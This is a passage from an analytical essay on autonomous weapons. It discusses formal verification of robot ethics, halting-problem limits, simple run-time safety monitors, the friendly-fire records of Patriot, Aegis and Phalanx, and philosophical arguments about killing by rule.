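but they would need an exact model of the world to do so. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore prove a weaker statement:

always (the program believes that nothing bad happens).

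To prove that a robot's program obeys its rules, researchers feed it every possible combination of sensor reports and check what it chooses. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of a robot searching a collapsed building. Researchers can prove that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss someone under the rubble, the robot may leave that person behind even though the proof is correct. A similar proof for a weapon would still hold if the weapon mistook an ambulance for an army lorry and destroyed it.

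Fisher and colleagues reply that we judge people similarly, by whether they made a competent decision with the information they had. A proof can rule out a machine that takes an action that is dangerous according to its own data. This is useful, but the proof doesn't cover how the machine formed its beliefs, and we also blame a soldier who fires without looking properly. Fisher and colleagues treat the accuracy of the machine's beliefs as a separate problem that needs other methods.

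Failed proofs can also reveal bugs. When the group tried to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, they found that it could try to move to two places at once if a new order arrived while it was recovering from a fault.

### Two people and a hole

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt Winfield's experiment with the robot and the hole as a program on a five-by-five grid. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

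The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and a person in danger. They proved only that a person was safe whenever the robot believed both that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. One person never fell in, but the other had about a 72% probability of falling in.

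The robot's opening move caused most of these falls. The robot went to a far corner because that was the safe square nearest its goal, and by the time it could detect the danger, the hole was in the way. The program evaluates only one action at a time, so it can make a harmless move that leaves it with only harmful ones. An armed robot might likewise drive into a crowded street without breaking a rule and then have no available action that doesn't endanger somebody.

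The team also checked the ethical component on its own, giving it four possible actions that could each have any mixture of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 combinations. The component selected an action that put a person in the hole only when every other action would have done so too. This is much stronger evidence about the component than the original experiment's 33 runs with two endangered robots, but it doesn't show that the robot's predictions are accurate.

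### The house that would not evacuate

A program can also obey its rules perfectly when the rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe smart-home software that followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. In a fire at night, people needed the lights to see their way out. The software ruled out the evacuation because the lights were a means of getting people out and also counted as a bad effect.

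The researchers who built the house software couldn't agree on how to repair it. The rules had looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them without noticing the problem. They therefore recommend checking that the program follows its rules and also testing the rules against scenarios where people already know the right answer, such as "always evacuate if there is a fire". For a weapon, lawyers could write many such scenarios, but only for situations they had thought of.

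### The engineer's code

Even a fully informed robot may face a question that no program can reliably answer. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, build up to one through four versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley:

1. A trolley is heading for a group of children, and you can only divert it towards some workmen. Neither choice is simply right.
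2. The trolley is heading for an empty track, but a known villain is ready to switch it towards the workmen. You can stop her only by shooting her. You don't know that she has just decided to let it pass.
3. The villain pulls the lever, and you don't know that rust has jammed the switch. Shooting her would again injure her for nothing.
4. The villain, who now claims to have reformed, has written software for a new automatic switch and hands over all of its code. A robot must decide whether the code could ever direct a train onto a track where people are working. If it could, the robot must keep her in custody, and if not, it must let her go.

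People would also fail in the first three cases. In the fourth, there is a right answer and the robot has all the information, but no program can find the right answer for every piece of code the engineer might have written. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard could do better.

The argument rests on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program doesn't always give the answer, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

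Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use it to build a contrary program, which takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. The contrary program then loops forever if the checker's answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a perfect checker can't exist.

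The problem remains even if the engineer promises that her code always finishes quickly. She could take any program *B* and write switch software that, when it receives a signal *n* characters long, runs the first *n* steps of *B* and misdirects the train if *B* has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but some signal will make it misdirect a train if and only if *B* eventually stops. A robot that could always judge such software correctly could solve the halting problem.

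### How much does the theorem rule out?

The mathematics is sound, but it rules out only a program that judges all code correctly. A program could still judge a great deal of code correctly and report "cannot tell" for the rest. Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial. They also recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. An army could reject any software that came without one.

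Real computers also have limited memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state a machine can be in. In practice there are far too many states to check, since even 300 bits of memory can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The robot in the railway example also has to consider everything the code might do on any input, whereas many rules for weapons concern only the next action. Software can apply "do not fire outside these coordinates" by comparing a position with a boundary, which takes a limited number of steps. The railway could similarly put a simple device between the software and the switch to block any command that would send a train towards the workers. The device wouldn't help the robot decide whether to release the engineer, but it would protect the workers from her code.

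Englert and colleagues also offer a military version, in which drones land on self-driving vehicles, inspect their software, and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. No drone could apply this rule correctly in every case. The problem comes from the rule's condition, and a rule that depended on whether a vehicle is now accelerating towards a crowd would avoid it.

They think their result strengthens the case for banning autonomous weapons, but the support is weak because the same theorem applies to the software in a hospital or a traffic light. Their worry that governments might excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable error is more convincing. An investigator could reply to that excuse by asking which unanswerable question the weapon had to answer, and who had given it that question.

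### A drone that never decides

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. He imagines a drone that has decided to strike an airbase. Civilians then suddenly gather there, apparently as human shields, and the drone must reconsider, but its calculation might never finish. If it doesn't, the drone would carry out the strike because that was its last decision. No other machine can determine in advance, for every such program, whether the program will reach a new decision. Passamonti concludes that machines which infer their moral principles from data can't be moral agents, and he leaves open how far this applies to machines with written rules.

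The conclusion doesn't follow from the halting problem, which rules out a checker that works for all programs. Engineers can still write a particular program that always finishes, or stop any program after two seconds. Passamonti also requires a moral agent to reach a decision in time in every circumstance. He says a human operator would always do so, which is doubtful, since people freeze under pressure.

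His example does show a bad design choice. The drone kills the civilians because its designers made "continue the strike" the default when it fails to decide. If the default were "abort", an endless calculation would make the army miss a target instead.

### A simple monitor

When software is too complicated to verify, engineers can add a much simpler run-time monitor, such as Arkin's governor, that checks each proposed action. If the action would break a rule or no valid answer arrives in time, the monitor switches the machine to a safe state. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites research on run-time verification of a system for grasping space debris.

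Take the rule against firing within 500 metres of a hospital. Let *d* be the measured distance from the target to the hospital and *e* the largest possible error in that measurement. The monitor permits the shot only if

*d* − *e* > 500.

If the measured distance *d* is 530 metres, the code allows the shot when the maximum error *e* is 20 metres and blocks it when *e* is 40. An engineer can prove that these few lines of code work for all values of *d* and *e*, even if a large neural network chose the target.

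Where possible, the monitor should have its own source for the hospital's location, so that it doesn't repeat errors in the drone's main map. Every command to fire also has to pass through the monitor, because it can't block a command that bypasses it.

### When holding fire is dangerous

Holding fire is usually a good default for a drone sent to attack a target, but a much worse one for a weapon that protects people. If a ship's air-defence gun holds fire because its software is uncertain, a missile may kill the crew. The smart home had a similar problem, since blocking the evacuation left everyone inside a burning building.

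Some machines can't simply stop. An aircraft low on fuel has to land somewhere, and a missile in flight will come down even if the monitor cancels the attack. Engineers need a list of fallbacks, such as an empty field first and the sea second, and the machine must still be able to reach one of them. If a missile needs eight seconds to turn away from a town, a monitor that detects the problem with five seconds left is too late.

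The monitor therefore has to predict danger and intervene while a safe option remains. Prediction makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify. It will also block more lawful attacks, because it has to intervene before it can determine whether the danger is real. Commanders can make the monitor's task easier by using such weapons only where a safe option is always close, for example over open water with no ships nearby.

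### Systems that learn

Learned components are harder to verify because engineers can't easily specify what the components should do. "The aircraft prefers an empty field to a road" is easy to express in logic, but nobody has a complete logical definition of what an ambulance looks like in a camera image. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full formal verification as unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly for this reason. Dennis and Fisher think purely learned ethical systems may currently be impossible to verify formally, though engineers can still test them.

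They see more promise in systems that learn rules or priorities and then store them explicitly. Such a system could check each new set of priorities against standard scenarios and alert people to any conflict with ordinary ethics. These checks would help with a machine that learns when to hold fire, but not with one whose training left it bad at recognising ambulances.

Recent research has extended formal methods to some systems of this kind. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao used automated theorem proving to check ethical requirements on loan-prediction software and on COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Ghosh and Smith applied a related method to an autonomous drone in changing surroundings. *Formal Raising* proposes verifying ethical requirements throughout an AI system's development and resolving conflicts between rules with an adjustable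 order of priority. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, which describe mathematically how a system moves between states, to check models that make ethical decisions based on risk. All these methods require people to state the ethical requirement precisely first.

Engineers therefore still depend heavily on testing to check how reliably a network recognises targets. If a network makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the trials. They would have to repeat the trials each time they retrained the network. The proof for the hospital monitor would remain valid, because retraining doesn't change the monitor's code.

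## How have weapons that run on fixed rules performed?

Armies used weapons with fixed firing rules long before anyone tried to verify such rules with logic. Some of these weapons have performed terribly and others very well, depending less on how cleverly people wrote the rules than on what else was nearby when the weapon applied them.

### A weapon with one rule

A child or a cow will set off an anti-personnel landmine just as a soldier will. An anti-vehicle mine usually needs more than 100 kilograms of pressure, so a tractor will set it off but a person on foot normally won't. The higher threshold changes who is at risk, but it brings the rule no closer to the legal distinction between military and civilian, and the rule still applies indefinitely.

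Governments have tried two remedies. A 1996 protocol to the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva experts meet, restricts where anti-personnel mines may be used and how long they may stay active. An army that lays them outside a fenced, marked and guarded area must use mines that destroy themselves, with a backup that deactivates any that fail to. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days, which could still leave ten live mines in a field of 10,000.

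The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids mines set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". It still allows a soldier to watch a charge and detonate it by command, so the ban applies to the automatic trigger. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of using mines against an invasion.

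### Aegis and Phalanx

Fixed rules suit air defence much better, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship, just above the waves, at the speed of sound. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crew can write "doctrine statements", which specify what the system should do with any object that fits a description. An invented example might be:

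The weapon engages any object that is within 15 miles, heading for the ship, moving faster than 500 mph, below 1,000 feet, and not giving a friendly reply.

The "friendly reply" comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship or battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers with a code. The crew sets the numbers for the waters it is in and can switch a statement off. It also chooses whether a match only raises an alert, prepares a shot for approval, or makes the system fire by itself. In this example, an airliner at 35,000 feet fails the altitude test, but a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder meets every condition.

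Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. A missile travelling at the speed of sound covers the final 1.5 kilometres in less than five seconds, which is too little time for anyone to approve the shot, so people decide beforehand when to put the gun in automatic mode. After that, they can only order it to stop. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett mistakenly fired at a cloud of metal decoy strips released by the battleship USS Missouri, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

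Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system among weapons that can select and attack targets under defined conditions. Cook wrote in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019) that armed forces had so far used supervised weapons of this type only to defend against incoming missiles, mortars and artillery. Armed forces also choose how much to rely on the automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways.

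### The Tornado

In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each attack. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), a memoir and analysis by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

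The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like the battery's own. It based this on the Tornado's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a jet descending towards its airfield met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

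The battery's equipment for the encrypted IFF code was working, but the Tornado sent no reply, most likely because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry found that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would presumably have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

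The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

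The inquiry also calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but people launched the missile, and the term means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had less information about the wider air picture.

US Central Command, in its own investigation, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both investigations found that the crew obeyed its rules of engagement. The computer also seems to have applied its criteria as written. Much of the fault therefore lay in decisions people had made earlier, above all the decision to count a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, which endangers any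 friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

### The Hornet

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each launch, so, according to Hawley, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet flying near Karbala.

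In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker, searching for the nonexistent missile, detected White's jet.

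According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), however, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre then ordered two launches. The accounts may be closer than they look, since Hawley admits that the order to ready the launchers amounted to an order to fire, but they still differ on what the radar had detected.

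Central Command adds that each battery's report made the operators more confident in the others. But Patriot batteries share their software and criteria, so whatever causes an error in one may well cause the same error in another, and a second report is much weaker evidence than it appears. If two batteries were independent and each made a certain mistake once in 100 cases, both would make it in the same case only once in 10,000.

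### How good was the Patriot's record?

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that all nine succeeded.

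Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements, and two of them, or 18%, killed friendly airmen. The two rates differ so much because real targets were rare, as with the drone over the town of 20 fighters. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

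The board thought the largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a few missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying. Hawley traces the mismatch to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from that system. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. Commanders changed their minds after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

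In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because of a rounding error in how its computer kept time. The computer counted in tenths of a second, and each tenth carried an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses this case to argue that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only at the end of a project, when it is too late to change the design.

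To prevent more friendly fire, the board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that people can do the job, because he thinks nobody can watch a screen for hours while nothing happens and then understand a crisis at once. The general who asked for his help described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Training had made the problem worse. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied.

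After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more during the invasion, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles either, so nobody learned what harm, if any, the restriction would have done. The Army has since added similar incidents to its training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

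### When the people are wrong

The worst air-defence error of this kind occurred on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which both civilian and military aircraft used. The Aegis data was largely right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew misread the data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing and concluded that a fighter was descending to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched when the aircraft was nine miles away.

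The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first public account, by Admiral William Crowe, with the findings of the inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty:

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
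| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The crew also remembered a military IFF signal, but Snopes reports that every console had shown a signal that both civilian and military aircraft use. The ship radioed warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, but not on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilots were most likely to answer.

The misreading of Flight 655 is the best case for letting software apply the criteria. Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that automatic recognition can reduce misidentification because time pressure, stress and lack of sleep don't affect it. Software would have prevented the misreading, but it couldn't have supplied good criteria. A doctrine statement that required the aircraft to be descending would have spared Flight 655, which was climbing. But a nervous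 crew might well have written a statement that covered any aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas and ignored radio warnings, and that would have killed the same 290 people.

Better displays haven't ended such mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile. The ship also fired at a second jet, but its missile fell into the sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the strike group had been in the Red Sea for only a week and was under attack by Houthi drones and missiles.

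### Drones that find their own targets

There is much less evidence about drones that search for targets on the ground. The Israeli Harpy has the best-documented limits. Cook says its users program it to search a defined area for radars that fit preset criteria. It can search for up to two and a half hours without an operator controlling it. Its area, time and type of target are therefore all limited, although not every radar is military.

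The more recent cases are harder to establish:

| Case | Reported limits | Source of the claim | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu 2 drone, Libya, 2020 | None published | A United Nations panel of experts | Whether it chose its own target, and whether anyone died |
| "Terminator" drones, Ukraine, 2024 | An area | A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry | The attack itself |
| Drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | An area and a trained type of target | Ukrainian investigators | Whether the software made the final choice |

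The second claim, published in New Scientist in June 2026, was that ten drones with no human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers and attacked a tank. A Ukrainian drone-maker said that "everything it sees will be killed". Weapon makers have reasons to exaggerate, but if he was right, only the boundary of the area protected anyone, and a medic or a wounded man inside it would have had no protection. Such a weapon is more like a minefield than like Phalanx, although it can operate only until its battery runs out.

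A person still marks the target for most Ukrainian drones, but that could be changing. In November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warned of growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying autonomous weapons, but they didn't name a weapon or an incident in their statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Deptula, who supports these weapons, lists loitering munitions from five countries among weapons with increasing autonomy. He says some weapons on his list have proved accurate and effective as autonomous systems, but he gives no error rates.

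The lack of confirmed mistakes is weak evidence that drones make few of them, because a drone's owner may never find out what it destroyed behind enemy lines while out of contact. By contrast, when the Patriot destroyed the Tornado, Britain knew it had lost an aircraft and two men, and investigators had the flight recorder, the wreckage and the witnesses.

### Where fixed criteria have worked

Fixed criteria have worked best against machines, especially missiles. Radar can measure a missile's speed and flight path, and a missile can't surrender or be a civilian. Rules for targeting people have no equally good measurements to rely on.

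The area also has to contain very few kinds of object besides the target. The Patriot attacked only what it classified as missiles, in a war zone with little civilian air traffic, but it still killed three airmen because many friendly jets were flying there. Commanders therefore need to know both how many civilians are in the area and what else could fit the target description, including their own aircraft with a broken transponder.

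The longer a weapon runs on a fixed rule, the more likely the facts behind the rule are to go out of date. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic during an attack can be fairly sure what will be around the ship for the next few minutes. The user of a Harpy has to be right about the weapon's surroundings for two and a half hours, and someone who lays an ordinary mine has to be right for decades. Some states want legal limits on area, time and target type for much the same reasons.

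Automation also helps when holding fire would be worse than firing. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. He warns that crews who trust the system too little during such an attack may also fail to cope.

These conditions fit a ship under missile attack in open water much better than a drone over a village. Almost all the good results come from defensive weapons aimed at objects, and nobody has published a comparable count of errors for an autonomous weapon that targets people.

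## Is killing by rule acceptable if the rules are obeyed?

Nobody has built an autonomous weapon that never mistakes a civilian for a fighter and never breaks one of its rules. Some people would object to such a weapon however well it worked, while others think an army that had one would be wrong to keep sending soldiers instead.

### Better than soldiers

The main argument for such weapons is that they could behave better than the soldiers they would replace. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, is convinced that robots can do this, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly in battle. He thinks the research is worth pursuing because fewer civilians would die.

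Arkin argues that a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while it is unsure of a target. It also needn't be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistake. He expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information from more sources before firing. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might deter some of those crimes.

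He adds that artificial intelligence lacks the usual motives for killing civilians, such as revenge, looting or the wish to wipe out a people. That is a fair point about the robot, but the officers who write its rules can have all of these motives.

The philosopher Don Howard makes the same comparison in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. His example is the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. He says a drone with Arkin's software would not have fired on its own, because its orders would normally include the coordinates of hospitals. This is plausible, as long as somebody had loaded the right coordinates before take-off.

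In *The Future of War*, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) argue that once weapons can reliably follow the laws of war and their rules of engagement, only those weapons should fight, and armies should withdraw their human soldiers and any autonomous weapons without such rules. They set aside whether anyone can build such weapons. They also suggest that a state could deter attack by threatening to send a swarm to poison the enemy's streams and burn its farms. A weapon that obeyed the laws of war couldn't carry out that threat, so their deterrence argument depends on the kind of weapon they want to prohibit.

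A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful deaths. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), John Danaher imagines a soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a weapon that does so 5% of the time. In 100 attacks, soldiers would hit 20 wrong targets and the weapon 5. But if cheap weapons led the army to make 500 attacks, the weapons would hit 25 wrong targets. Umbrello and colleagues acknowledge the worry that cheap, expendable weapons could make states more willing to fight.

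### What the survey of 2006 measured

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is an anonymous survey of American troops in Iraq, which an Army mental health team conducted in August and September 2006. According to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, it was the first survey in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines responded. Arkin reports most of the figures below, and the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gives those on torture.

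| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

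About 10% of the troops said that they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 37% of the soldiers said they had insulted or cursed noncombatants, 13% had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. The published figures differ on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Arkin's figures imply 55%, whereas Warner and colleagues give 44%.

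Howard calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted "staggering", but none of the conduct questions that Warner and colleagues list is about killing. Many of the answers also concern attitudes, and a soldier who says he would allow torture may never torture anyone. But soldiers may also have kept quiet about the worst things they did, even in an anonymous survey.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short and that anger is a factor, but it didn't cover robots, so it is poor evidence that they would do better. A drone would avoid abuses such as kicking a man during a house search, but it can't carry out the search. A fair comparison would also count the machine's recognition errors, which are unrelated to anger.

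Soldiers can also improve. After a second survey in 2007 found similar results, a division in Iraq gave its troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own leaders discussed clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade before and after the training. The share who reported damaging property without need fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so lighter combat in those months might explain part of the change. But if even half of the improvement came from the training, 90 minutes of it could raise the standard that robots have to beat.

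Fully autonomous weapons may be better compared with systems in which a person has to approve each attack than with soldiers acting alone. The Prindle Institute sees little reason to think that the fully autonomous weapons will be more precise. A system that requires approval could have most of the sensors and software that Arkin wants, as well as a person who can refuse. It would be slower, which matters a great deal when a ship is under missile attack and much less when a drone is watching a house.

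### Can morality be written down?

A machine could have a better record than soldiers and still lack something that killing in war requires. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that it would lack moral judgement. Danaher sets out their argument roughly like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce that judgement to a complete list of principles.
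2. People cannot do so.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This goes further than Hart's point about open texture, which is that we can be unsure whether a rule applies, as with the toy car. On McDowell's view, a rule can give the wrong answer even when it clearly applies.

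Danaher thinks both premises are much less certain than Purves and colleagues suppose. He points out that a machine might learn moral judgement from many examples without anyone writing the principles down. Howard is working on weapons of this kind, which would add learned moral habits to Arkin's rules. Arkin objects that operators couldn't reliably predict what such a machine would do and that it couldn't explain its choices. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too and mostly invent their justifications afterwards.

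Learning may well make a machine's behaviour acceptable, but this doesn't justify fixed rules, since people can't read learned habits in advance as they can a written list. A better defence of fixed rules is that a weapon doesn't need a complete morality. A gun that fires only at missiles over open sea needs very few moral rules, whereas a robot patrolling a town would need far more.

Purves and colleagues accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a soldier in finding targets and carrying out decisions. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what the law requires. He considers this understanding morally important even when they ignore it, though it does not seem to benefit their victims.

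### The right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second argument, which would apply even to a machine that always chose the right target. They say the just war tradition requires soldiers to act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, which a weapon doesn't have. So they think something is wrong with letting it choose whom to kill. They compare the machine to a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but doesn't care about the deaths. Most people would be uneasy about recruiting an army of such men.

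The comparison is slightly unfair to the machine. We distrust the sociopath largely because of what he might do when nobody is watching, but we have assumed that this machine would behave the same way unwatched. Purves and Jenkins themselves later pointed out another weakness, writing with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They note that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines.

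The argument also has an odd consequence for landmines. The objection applies to a mine that could recognise children and spare them, because it would choose its victims without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which kills children without choosing. Purves and colleagues accept this and reply that their objection is only one consideration, which the children's lives could outweigh. That is sensible, but it means the objection can't support an absolute ban.

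### Killings that the law permits

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collects stories of soldiers who didn't want to shoot an enemy who wasn't ready to fight, even though the shot was clear and lawful. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, didn't shoot an enemy soldier he saw running half-dressed along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands.

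In *Army of None* (2018), former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre recalls hiding with his team on a mountainside in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around them with some goats. They later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio to Taliban fighters. Scharre believes the law allowed them to shoot her, because she was taking part in hostilities, but nobody in the team suggested it.

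One argument against killing by rule is that the law permits some killings that a decent person would not commit, and a machine that attacks everyone it lawfully may attack will commit them. Perfect obedience to the law is therefore not enough to make the machine's killing acceptable.

An army can deal with the case of the girl quite easily. Many lawyers would dispute Scharre's reading of the law, and a commander can forbid attacks on children in the rules of engagement anyway. Under Arkin's design, the robot would also need an order that covered her before it could fire. The case of the trousers is much harder, because nobody would have thought to write a rule for it. If an army did write one, enemy soldiers might exploit it by fighting undressed.

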